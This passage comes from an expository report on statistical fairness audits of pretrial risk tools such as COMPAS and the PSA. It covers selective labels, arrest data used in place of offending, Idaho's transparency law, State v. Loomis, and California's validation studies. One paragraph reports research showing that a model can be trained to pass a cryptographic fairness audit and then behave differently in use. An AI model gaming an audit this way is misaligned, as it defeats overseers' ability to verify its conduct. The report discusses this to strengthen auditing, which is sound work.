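(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

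The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many people.

Few counties have that many. If a county releases 4,000 people a year, 15% of them are Hispanic, and a fifth of those have the score in question, the Hispanic sample grows by 120 people a year. Reaching 1,090 would take about nine years.

With only 200 people per group, the chance of detecting the same difference is about 22%. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, note that analysts usually declare a tool well calibrated when the group terms in the regression are not statistically significant. In a small county, a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

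A regression across all scores needs fewer people than a separate test at each score, but it assumes that risk changes with the score in a regular pattern. Several counties could also pool their data, but a tool may work differently in each county, and an audit of the combined data could miss a failure in one of them.

### Which criteria do bad records distort?

A larger sample does not correct errors in the records. The effect depends on the criterion:

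| Criterion | Outcomes missing for detained people | Arrest used in place of offending | Race or ethnicity badly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding protected traits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Equal flagging rates | No effect if the audit counts everyone scored | No effect | Distorted |
| Calibration within groups | Distorted if judges select people differently by group | Distorted | Distorted |
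| Predictive parity | Distorted if judges select people differently by group | Distorted | Distorted |
| Error rate balance | Distorted, often even if judges treat groups alike | Distorted | Distorted |

Similar treatment of similar individuals does not depend on outcomes or group totals, so it mostly avoids these problems.

### Missing outcomes for detained people

Researchers call the first problem "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example, because earlier bail decisions affect whether the outcomes that risk tools predict can be observed.

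Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 of them in each group would be rearrested if released. Judges also consider facts outside the score. In group A, they detain 20 of the flagged people, 16 of whom would have been rearrested. In group B, they detain 60, 44 of whom would have been rearrested. Among the flagged people who are released, 55% of group A (44 of 80) and 40% of group B (16 of 40) are rearrested. The tool therefore appears to fail predictive parity, although it meets that criterion because the rate among all flagged people would be 60% in both groups if everyone were released.

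Detention also changes the measured error rates. Suppose each group also has 400 unflagged people, all released, and 360 of them have no new arrest. The true false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but an auditor who sees only released people will calculate 9.1% for group A and 6.3% for group B. Because the judges detain more of group B, the tool appears to treat that group more leniently.

An auditor can at least report the lowest and highest possible rates. The true rate of new arrests among group B's flagged people would be 16% if none of its 60 detained people would have had a new arrest, and 76% if all of them would have. That range is too wide to settle most disputes.

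In some large courts, economists can do better. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Chance largely determined which of 268 judges heard a case, so each judge saw similar defendants, but some judges released far more of them. The economists measured how outcomes varied with judges' leniency, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

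They applied this method to an algorithm of their own that did not use race. When they set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Their estimates also imply that it would have released 65% of the white defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if released, compared with 49% of such black defendants.

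An audit using only released people would have understated the 7.9-point gap by 1.2 points. This distortion was small in New York, but it could be larger in a county that detains most of the people it flags. A county with four judges could not use the method to measure the distortion.

Missing outcomes also affect attempts to repair a tool. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) shows that a tool adjusted to be fair on selectively collected data can remain unfair in the full population. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used their New York method to correct for this. A conventional algorithm gave black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Adjusting inputs such as prior convictions removed the gap, and the adjusted algorithm's mean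 squared error, a measure of how far predictions miss, was 12.1% lower. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, and its legal status is unclear.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Even for released people, an arrest record does not show who committed an offense. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) calculate how much undetected offending would change an audit's conclusions. For simplicity, they assume that arrests capture all offending by black defendants but miss some by white defendants, and that everyone arrested has offended.

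If 12% of white defendants in Broward County had reoffended without being arrested, black and white defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. COMPAS would still fail error rate balance, no matter how many of those unarrested reoffenders it had flagged. Depending on that number, the researchers' formulas, applied to ProPublica's counts, give a false positive rate between 5% and 29% for white defendants, compared with 45% for black defendants. The false negative rate would be between 37% and 60% for white defendants, compared with 28% for black defendants.

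The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is much more fragile. If hidden offenders made up 7% of white defendants, the tool would fail the regression test whatever their scores were. In a test that compares the groups at each score separately, 20 hidden offenders who all scored 8 would be enough to make the tool fail.

Offenses that don't lead to arrest can also make a calibrated tool look biased. A tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, but that apparent overestimate could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest.

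These calculations assume that police miss more white offenders than black ones. That is plausible for drug crimes, but the evidence on violence is mixed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police agencies with a larger share of black offenders made arrests in fewer cases.

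The study covers only reported crimes with one victim and one offender. Still, it weakens the case for treating violent arrests as an unbiased measure and suggests that a single national correction would be wrong for many counties. Auditors can instead publish how much hidden offending would reverse their conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that amount is plausible locally. They can also report missed court dates separately from arrests.

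There are also statistical corrections for badly recorded outcomes. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents one and compares its predictions with Virginia's VPRAI. However, the comparison includes only released people, so the correction doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes for people who were detained.

### Race and ethnicity records

An auditor who compares groups needs to know who belongs to each one. In the data that Fogliato and colleagues used for their 2021 study, the ethnicity field did not exist until 2012 and was often empty afterward. Almost every Hispanic victim was recorded as white. The researchers could not separate Hispanic people from the other groups.

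Suppose a tool flags 40% of black defendants, 40% of Hispanic defendants and 20% of non-Hispanic white defendants. If Hispanic people make up 30% of those recorded as white, the flag rate for that group is 26%. The recorded gap between black and white defendants shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the audit does not show the disparity between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white defendants.

The best remedy for unreliable race and ethnicity records is to ask people for this information when they enter the system and keep the answers from whoever calculates the score. For older records, auditors can compare several databases and publish how often entries are missing or disagree. They can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, but this introduces other errors.

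### How much access does an auditor need?

Anyone can use published scoring rules to confirm that race is not an input. To test calibration or error rates, an auditor needs records of individual scores and outcomes, which a court can release without names or share under a confidentiality agreement.

When the scoring rule is secret, a judge can order the company to let experts inspect it. Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, argue that trade secrecy should not prevent this, because a protective order can bar the experts from disclosing what they learn. They also want a snapshot of every assessment saved, with the algorithm, the defendant's information and any other data it used. An expert could then reproduce the score exactly, even if the company had since changed the software. The inputs would need little storage, since 100 of them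 would take up about 4,000 bytes.

This kind of access suits a defendant who disputes a score, but one person's case cannot reveal a difference between groups. If the protective order also prevents publication, the inspection is not a public audit.

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret rule without revealing it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Their alternative has two parts:

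- The developer publishes a *commitment* to the scoring rule, another to the defendant's information and a third to the score. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding its contents while preventing anyone from changing them later.
- The developer then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone confirm that the committed rule, applied to the committed information, produces the committed score. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the information.

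This can establish that a company used the same rule for everyone, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the rule is good policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

Newer systems can prove statements about groups. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system with three stages. The developer first proves that a secret model meets a fairness limit on a chosen dataset. While the model is in use, each client sends the auditor a sealed record of the information it submitted and the answer it received. The auditor later checks a sample of these records to confirm that the answers came from the same model, and tests whether the model also met the limit for its real clients. For a model with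 42.5 million parameters, the audit takes about ten seconds per query.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score from a model's parameters and summary statistics about each group, without checking individual predictions. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. The method covers equal flagging rates and can extend to one of the two conditions of error rate balance.

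Speed is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a small pretrial tool. The choice of test data is a greater concern. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the test data in advance can train a model to pass a cryptographic audit and then behave differently in use. One model in the paper could be certified as more than 99% accurate but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine earlier methods reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

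An audit should test the tool on data its developer has not seen. The public Broward County records would be a poor choice because any developer can download them.

OATH also poses a legal problem because its first stage makes a model fair by giving each group its own cut-off, which an American court would probably subject to strict scrutiny. Cryptographic proofs also inherit every flaw in the arrest and race records. Such proofs would be most useful for a proprietary tool such as COMPAS.

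### Testing the policy as well as the tool

A tool can do what the rules require even if the rules don't achieve their purpose. A September 2026 study of a different kind of court software shows how an audit can detect this. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing the suspect's race. Before they read a police report, their office must remove explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and descriptions of skin color. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they had developed to remove these details with a language model. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

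The researchers first tested whether bc2 followed the law. They collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and selected 1,067 suitable ones. After bc2 processed these, 3.3% still contained something the law required it to remove. An early version missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and the testing helped the researchers correct such mistakes. They used the same reports to find errors and to measure the improvement, so the true failure rate may be higher.

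They then tested whether the law itself could hide a person's race. Using 1,445 reports, they measured how well a statistical model could distinguish white from non-white suspects within the same county:

| Information available to the model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the removals required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's additional removals | 0.627 |
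| Basic facts that a prosecutor must know | 0.529 |

Complying with the law still left considerable clues to race, with a score above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The program also removes addresses, neighborhoods, hairstyles and eye color, which eliminated 43.1% of the remaining signal beyond the basic facts. The researchers suggest that California extend its rules to cover these details.

The second test has limits. A language model rated the clues in each report, and prosecutors may be better or worse at noticing them. The race labels came from police and may not match how people identify themselves. The researchers were also examining their own software, so the study would not meet the independence standard of a criterion audit. The study also does not show whether hiding race changed charging decisions, which the researchers have examined in a separate randomized trial.

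An auditor of a pretrial tool could use the same two-part approach. If a county adopted equal false positive rates to reduce racial gaps in detention, the auditor could check whether the tool met the criterion and then whether the gaps had narrowed. The county knows whom it detained, so the second check would not require guessing what those people would have done if released.

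## What do American statutes and court rulings require?

In February 2019, a bill in the Idaho House would have banned any pretrial risk tool until someone showed it to be "free of bias". The bill defined that phrase using a statistical fairness criterion, but lawmakers removed the test before they passed the bill. California, Illinois and New Jersey also have laws about bias in these tools, but none of them sets a measurable standard for it. Courts have mainly addressed how far a judge may rely on a score. Equal protection law restricts some of the changes that would make a tool's results more equal.

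### Idaho's "free of bias" test

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) treated a tool as free of bias if formal testing had shown it "to predict successfully at the same rate" for people in protected classes as for people outside them, and if "the rate of error" was balanced between the two. Neither the state nor any county could use a tool until it had passed for every class that state or federal law protects from discrimination. Whoever used the tool also had to post a validation report online. The bill gave no cut-off, follow-up period or tolerance. It also did not define "predict successfully", and whether any tool could have passed depends on that definition.

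If a prediction counts as successful when a flagged person is rearrested, the bill was in effect a ban on risk tools, because it required both predictive parity and error rate balance. Chouldechova's equation shows that an imperfect tool cannot meet both when base rates differ between groups. Sex is a protected class as well as race, and men have higher rearrest rates than women on average, so a tool would probably have failed on sex even in a county where every racial group had the same base rate.

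If any correct prediction counts as successful, whether or not the person was flagged, the bill required equal overall accuracy across groups. That standard gives defendants little protection, because a tool can meet it while making different kinds of errors in each group. Suppose a tool is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups. It wrongly flags 200 people in one group, and in the other it fails to flag 200 people who have a new arrest. Its accuracy is 80% in both. The Broward County data are a milder example. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants.

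A third reading combines equal overall accuracy with error rate balance. The share of a group that a tool misjudges is:

base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When two groups have different base rates but the same false positive and false negative rates, a tool can be equally accurate for both groups only if the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. With both rates at 30%, for example, it would be 70% accurate in every group. Passing this test would have been difficult but possible. However, a developer would usually have to treat the groups differently, for instance by using separate cut-offs, which raises constitutional problems.

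Equal overall accuracy is the least natural reading of the definition. The share of errors is whatever remains after the correct predictions, so this reading makes the second half of the definition redundant, and courts generally try to give every clause of a statute some effect. The bill's sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, also seems to have cared about the direction of the errors. He complained in Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019) that some tools overestimate how likely white people are to stay out of trouble.

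### Why legislators dropped the test

*The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Chaney, 2019) reports that the biggest resistance to the bill came when it emerged that nobody could show the tools to be free of bias. People who used the tools "basically admitted" that the tools were likely to be biased, so the bill would have ended their use. This admission is weaker evidence against the tools than it sounds, because under the strictest reading of the bill, even a tool that gave the same score to everyone with the same risk would have failed.

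Chaney wrote in his article that he wanted to keep the tools because he hoped research might improve them. But in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather eliminate them than use a biased system. According to the same report, opponents worried that a strict rule on bias would block reforms that rely on risk tools.

The bill's supporters may have strengthened that objection. Kathy Griesmyer of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho testified for the bill but said that the tools "cannot avoid racial bias", according to KTVB's *Predicting risk*. A legislator who believed her would have concluded that the bill amounted to a ban on the tools. Griesmyer later said she thought people had seen the bill as an attack on the tool used in Ada County, which includes Boise.

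Chaney and his colleagues settled on openness instead. He had expected developers to resist, but John Arnold, speaking for Arnold Ventures, supported the proposal. Arnold thought companies might leave the field if they could not protect their intellectual property, and suggested that philanthropies supply the tools. Openness posed little risk to his own organization because the PSA's scoring rules are public. At this stage, Chaney reports opposition only from the state's criminal defense lawyers, who pointed to an existing agreement on a package of bail legislation for 2020. The bill passed the Idaho House 66 to 2 and the Senate 33 to 0, and the governor signed it on March 28, 2019.

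### What the enacted law does

The final version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), has three main provisions:

- The public may inspect, audit and test everything the builder used to build or validate a tool, along with later records and policies on its use and validation.
- If a court has considered a score in a criminal case, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
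- No builder or user may claim trade secrecy or other intellectual property rights to block discovery of the material in the first provision. Discovery is the process by which the parties to a case obtain evidence. The rule applies in criminal and civil cases.

An earlier amendment in the Idaho Legislature would have barred "trade secret or other protections". The final wording is narrower, so a county might still resist disclosure for another reason, such as privacy.

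The enacted law requires openness but no audit. It doesn't require anyone to validate a tool, compare its results across groups or post a report, and it states no penalty for secrecy. A county that has never validated its tool may have no local study to disclose. Defendants' right to see the calculations is more useful because it lets them check both the facts and the arithmetic.

EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), a notice from a privacy group, described Idaho as the first state with such a law. There is little evidence that anyone has used the law. Later that year, EPIC (2019) obtained a scoring guide, training materials and two validation studies, done thirteen years apart, from the Idaho Department of Correction, but these records concerned the LSI-R, a tool for people in the corrections system, and EPIC described its request as an ordinary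 public records request. Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, told legislators he would like to study the pretrial tools if he could get the data. Ada County reported that 91% of about 5,700 people it had assessed committed no new crime after release, but that figure does not show whether the scores worked equally well for different groups.

*Idaho Code § 19-1910* still contained the same provisions in 2026. The Idaho Supreme Court's order *In Re* (2024) allows Idaho courts to consider only approved tools, which are the VPRAI and the PSA, from January 1, 2025. It also adds a consequence that the statute lacks, because courts may continue to consider these tools only if they are validated locally within five years of that date and every five years afterward. The court's bail rule also lists an approved tool's results among the factors for judges to consider.

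This order makes the 2019 law more useful, since anyone should be able to inspect the records from the required validations. It also makes the ban on trade secret claims matter less in bail hearings, because both approved tools already have public scoring rules. But the order does not mention bias, so a county could satisfy it with a study that never compares groups. It is also unclear how much a county may change an approved tool. Ada County based its tool on Virginia's, and Canyon County changed how Virginia's instrument treats missed court dates. Bannock County, which adopted the PSA in 2023, has been collecting 18 months of data for a local validation.

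### California, Illinois and New Jersey

California requires the group comparison that Idaho's law omits. Penal Code section 1320.35, enacted in 2019, defines "validate" as measuring a tool's accuracy and any "disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. Pretrial agencies had to validate their tools by 2021 and must do so again at least once every three years, using recent local data where possible. They must publish each tool's items, weights and validation studies. They must also choose a tool that allows this disclosure, which effectively rules out tools with secret formulas.

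The statute does not say how large a disparity is acceptable, or which disparity matters. Its annual statewide report must include "predictive accuracy" by race, but an agency could supply the area under the curve, which does not assess fairness between groups. The report must also give the share of each race at each risk level, and the share of all released people at each level who succeed. A reader could use those figures to check whether the tool flags each race at the same rate. Checking calibration would require success rates for each race at each risk level, which the list of required figures does not clearly include.

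California's penalty for agencies that don't meet its validation and publication rules is mild: the Judicial Council leaves them off its list of agencies that do. An agency whose study finds a large racial disparity can still be listed as long as it publishes the study.

Illinois and New Jersey refer to discrimination instead. Nguyen and colleagues quote an Illinois clause that bars the statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, educational level, socioeconomic status or neighborhood. Under New Jersey's clause, recommendations for pretrial release "shall not be discriminatory" based on race, ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status. Neither clause specifies how to measure discrimination.

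Although the two clauses are alike, Nguyen and colleagues treat the Illinois clause as a rule about group outcomes and the New Jersey clause as a rule against using gender as an input. Either clause could be read either way, and a tool can satisfy one reading while violating the other. A tool that ignores sex gives otherwise identical men and women the same score, but it may overestimate women's risk. Using sex to correct the estimate means giving them different scores. Socioeconomic status presents a similar problem for the VPRAI, which adds a point for unemployment.

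| Law or order | Fairness criterion | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho bill as introduced, 2019 | "Free of bias", with several possible meanings | Validation report online; underlying records open | No use until the tool passes |
| Idaho law as enacted, 2019 | None | Records on building, validation and use open to the public | None stated |
| Idaho Supreme Court order, 2024 | None | None in the order | Courts stop considering a tool without a recent local validation |
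| California, 2019 | None, though agencies must measure bias | Items, weights, validation studies and annual figures | Absence from a public list |
| Illinois clause | No discrimination on five grounds; no measure given | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| New Jersey clause | No discrimination on four grounds; no measure given | None in the clause | None in the clause |

Federal policy could weaken these state rules. In March 2026, the White House released a national framework that calls for federal policy to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Jonathan Wroblewski, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, noted this in an article introducing the work of Astrachan and colleagues. The framework is a proposal, and its effect on pretrial tools would depend on the wording of any resulting law. A law limited to AI might not cover the PSA, which is a points table. A state could also argue that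 it is deciding what evidence its own judges may consider rather than regulating an AI company.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk tools, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerns a prison sentence rather than bail. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, including one for pretrial risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

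Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret. Earlier rulings had given defendants a right to see and respond to the information behind a sentence. The court replied that Loomis and the judge had the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, such as how many times he had been arrested before (12). It said he could correct an error or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

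Checking the data protects a defendant against errors in it but not against a bad formula. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much they had raised his score. The invented defendant in Virginia can see that his theft charge accounts for 3 of his 8 points, so he can argue that this is too many.

His second objection was that COMPAS describes groups, not individuals. The court agreed that it does, but held that a judge could still give an individualized sentence by weighing the score with other evidence.

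Loomis's third objection was to the use of sex. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex because the formula was secret. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS used the same questions for men and women and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court approved the practice either way, reasoning that it makes predictions more accurate and that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women.

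The accuracy argument fits Loomis's description of COMPAS better than it fits the state's description. Ranking women only against other women can give the same score to a woman and a man whose risks differ, which may explain the gap that ProPublica found between the sexes in Broward County. The court could not check which description was right.

Loomis lost, but the ruling limits what judges in Wisconsin may do with COMPAS at sentencing. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also include these warnings:

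- The company has used its trade secret claim to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The tool was made for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

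The warning about minority offenders contains no figures or fairness criterion, so a judge cannot tell from it whether a black defendant's score is too high, too low or about right. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that the warnings should change as new data arrive, so a public audit of COMPAS in Wisconsin could replace this one with a measured result.

The ruling does not govern bail, because Loomis objected only to the use of risk scores at sentencing. Its main limit, on using scores to decide whether to jail someone, would also be hard to apply to bail. The limit suits a tool that plans treatment, but many bail hearings are mainly about whether to jail someone.

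By 2020, courts in other states had reached similar answers or left similar questions open, according to *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Gersen and colleagues, 2020). A Michigan appeals court allowed COMPAS at sentencing in 2019 because judges were free to decide how much weight to give it. Iowa's Supreme Court declined, for procedural reasons, to rule on the constitutional claims in two 2018 cases about risk tools at sentencing.

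### Can a defendant see a secret formula?

Idaho's ban on trade secret claims responded to courts elsewhere that had let developers keep their software secret. Chaney cites a 2015 California case in which an appeals court let the developer of a forensic program withhold all of its source code from Martell Chubbs, though the program had helped convict him. The court could have ordered disclosure under seal. Legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, whose work influenced Chaney's bill, argues that criminal courts do not need a trade secret privilege because protective orders can keep the information from competitors.

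A federal court in New York took roughly that approach in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). Under strict confidentiality rules, it let the plaintiffs' expert inspect data used to train COMPAS for evidence that the tool penalized people who had offended as juveniles for their youth. Nguyen and colleagues read this as an implicit stance against using age. That reading goes too far, because the court did not rule on what the evidence shows by letting the expert look for it.

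Even when a formula is public, its developer may not be liable for a bad result. In New Jersey, a lawsuit on behalf of a man killed by a released defendant made a product liability claim against the PSA's developer. Brenner and colleagues report that a federal judge dismissed it in 2019 because the PSA was not a "product". If other courts agree, a developer's promise about fairness will need a statute or contract to make it enforceable.

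### How equal protection law limits the repair of a tool

The US Constitution does not require a pretrial tool to meet any of the statistical criteria for group fairness. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid solely because it affects a larger share of one race than another, though that disparity can be evidence of discrimination. Error rates as unequal as those of COMPAS in Broward County would therefore not by themselves make a race-neutral tool unconstitutional.

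Deliberately treating people differently by race is much harder to defend. Courts use three levels of review, which Nguyen and colleagues apply to risk tools:

| Trait | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Race or national origin | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Sex | An important interest, and a substantial connection to it |
| Age or disability | A legitimate interest, and a rational connection to it |

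A developer could reduce a gap in false positive rates by giving black defendants a higher cut-off or subtracting points from their scores. Either change classifies people by race, so a court would probably apply the strictest review. A separate scoring table for each race, meant to keep scores calibrated, would face the same problem. The unequal result is therefore easier to defend legally than the most direct way to fix it. Idaho's original bill would also have faced this difficulty if it required balanced error rates.

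A developer has safer options that apply the same rule to everyone, such as dropping an item that widens the gap, predicting missed court dates instead of arrests, or raising the cut-off for all defendants. An audit by race is safer still, because it uses race only to count results and does not change anyone's score.

A published audit might still have legal effects if officials ignore it, because it could help to show what they knew when they kept using a tool. That depends on whether claims like the one in *Henderson v. Stensberg*, a Wisconsin parole case, can succeed. The plaintiff alleged that officials had supported COMPAS despite knowing that it was biased against African Americans, and had refused to pay Northpointe for an upgrade that would correct the bias. In March 2020, a federal court distinguished this claim from the one in *Loomis* and denied Northpointe's motion to dismiss,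 but it did not decide whether the tool discriminated.

The constitutionality of using sex as an input is less settled. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court held that statistics about young men and drinking did not justify the difference. But Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court never tested COMPAS against that precedent. A state defending the use of sex would have to show that it is substantially related to an important interest such as public safety. Women's lower rearrest rates in Broward County would support that defense, but *Craig* suggests that an accurate average may not be enough. State rules also differ. Nguyen and colleagues found that Pennsylvania's rules allow both age and sex in risk tools, while the rules they cite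 from Oregon and Illinois include neither.

Their survey of constitutional law, statutes and regulations found two kinds of fairness rules in specific policies, those on which facts a tool may use and those on how it affects groups. They found no statute or regulation that adopts the criterion of treating similar individuals similarly. Yet that criterion is close to how the Supreme Court described equal protection in a 1920 case: "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike".

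To write that idea into a statute, a legislature would have to decide which differences between defendants matter, and existing laws are inconsistent on this point. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 lists employment among the facts judges should consider. The Illinois clause prohibits a tool from discriminating by socioeconomic status, so a man scored as riskier because he had no job could argue that the tool violated the clause.

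## What did California's compulsory published validations show?

California probably has the fullest public record of how pretrial risk tools perform for different groups. State law required validation, and researchers for the state's courts published studies in 2021 and 2022. The tools ranked people by risk reasonably well in every racial group the researchers could test, but the same score often meant a different risk for men than for women, or for people of different races.

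### The pilot program

In 2019, the California Legislature gave the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, $75 million for a pretrial pilot program. The Council awarded about $68 million to 16 projects in 17 county courts, since Nevada and Sierra Counties applied together. Los Angeles received the largest grant, $17.3 million, while San Joaquin asked for no money, according to CSAC, the state association of counties. Judges in the pilot had to consider releasing people before their first court appearance. They usually did this remotely, with a risk score to inform the decision.

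The state's validation law, the California Legislature's *SB36* (2019), lets agencies work with the Council on their validation studies, and the Council conducted the studies for the pilot counties. The Council had not built any of the tools, but it ran the program that used them. Its reports set no limit on how much a score's meaning could differ between groups, so they could show differences but not that a tool had failed.

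### Results by tool in 2021

The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) covers October 2019 to December 2020. The counties made 134,253 assessments in that period, but the researchers could use only 23,353 bookings. They needed people who had been released and whose cases had finished, so that they could observe the whole pretrial period. In Sacramento, 3,561 assessed bookings had finished cases, but only 1,303 of those involved a released person. In Alameda, the figures were 3,118 and 368.

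Across all the counties, about 40% of the finished cases involved someone who had been free before trial. The other 60% had no outcomes to study, so the selective labels problem is serious. If officials jailed the riskiest black defendants more consistently than the riskiest white defendants, the tool would seem to overstate black defendants' risk even if it did not.

The researchers rated each tool's area under the curve on a common scale, where 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is good and anything higher is excellent. The labels are generous, since guessing would score 0.5. VPRAI-R is the revised version of Virginia's tool.

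| Tool | Bookings studied | Excellent | Good | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 14,849 | New arrest | Missed court, new charges, new conviction | New violent arrest |
| VPRAI | 6,980 | – | Missed court, new arrest, new charges, new conviction | New violent arrest |
| VPRAI-R | 780 | Missed court, new arrest | New charges, new conviction, new violent arrest | – |
| ORAS-PAT | 835 | New charges | New arrest, new conviction | Missed court, new violent arrest |

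Kings County used another variant of the VPRAI, but it had too few usable bookings for any validation.

Los Angeles supplied 89% of the PSA bookings, so the statewide PSA ratings mostly describe Los Angeles. In the Council's later *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* for Sacramento County alone (2022), the PSA was good at predicting missed court dates but only fair at predicting every other outcome, including new arrests.

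In 2021, only the PSA and the original VPRAI had samples large enough for the researchers to compare groups. Black people were less likely than white people with the same PSA score to have a new arrest, new charges or a new conviction, but more likely to have a new arrest for violence. Women were less likely than men with the same score to have any of the five outcomes.

The direction of the VPRAI's errors by race depended on the score. At low scores, black people were more likely than white people to miss court or have a new arrest, but at a score of 6 they were less likely. When the researchers used a regression that assumed the same racial gap at every score, they found a difference only in violent arrests. The other differences appeared when they let the gap vary with the score.

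The VPRAI's errors by sex canceled out. At the same score, women were less likely than men to have a new arrest but more likely to miss court. When the researchers combined the two outcomes, they found no significant difference. The VPRAI gives a single score for any pretrial failure, so on this evidence its developer could have kept a promise of calibration by sex. A judge who read the score mainly as a forecast of crime would still have overestimated women's risk.

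### Results by county in 2022

The next round of studies had far more data. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) summarizes the results for eight of the 17 counties. The last two columns below show the number of outcomes for which people with the same score had significantly different results. The researchers tested five outcomes for the PSA and six for the other tools, which also predict a combined outcome.

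| County | Tool | Bookings studied | Differences by race or ethnicity | Differences by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | PSA | 24,972 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sacramento | PSA | 10,476 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| San Joaquin | VPRAI | 4,816 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Ventura | ORAS-PAT | 2,440 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Alameda | VPRAI-R | 2,439 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Sonoma | PSA | 1,546 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
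| San Mateo | VPRAI-R | 1,372 | 3 of 6 | Not tested |
| Tulare | PSA | 1,146 | 0 of 5 | Not tested |

Seven of the eight counties had at least one difference by race or ethnicity, and five of the six counties with enough women to test had at least one by sex. The number of differences is a poor basis for ranking the counties because larger samples reveal smaller differences. Los Angeles would probably have more differences than Tulare even if the PSA worked equally well in both. In Tulare, where no difference by race or ethnicity was found, the comparison was between 300 white people and 735 Hispanic people. Ventura, Sonoma and Tulare had too few black defendants for any comparison.

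The Council compared groups only when there were at least 1,000 bookings overall and more than 200 in each group. Samples near those minimums, such as the 257 women in Sonoma's test by sex, could miss a gap of a few points, even with a regression across all scores. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a statistically significant difference could be too small to matter. The Council's summary table does not give the size or direction of any difference.

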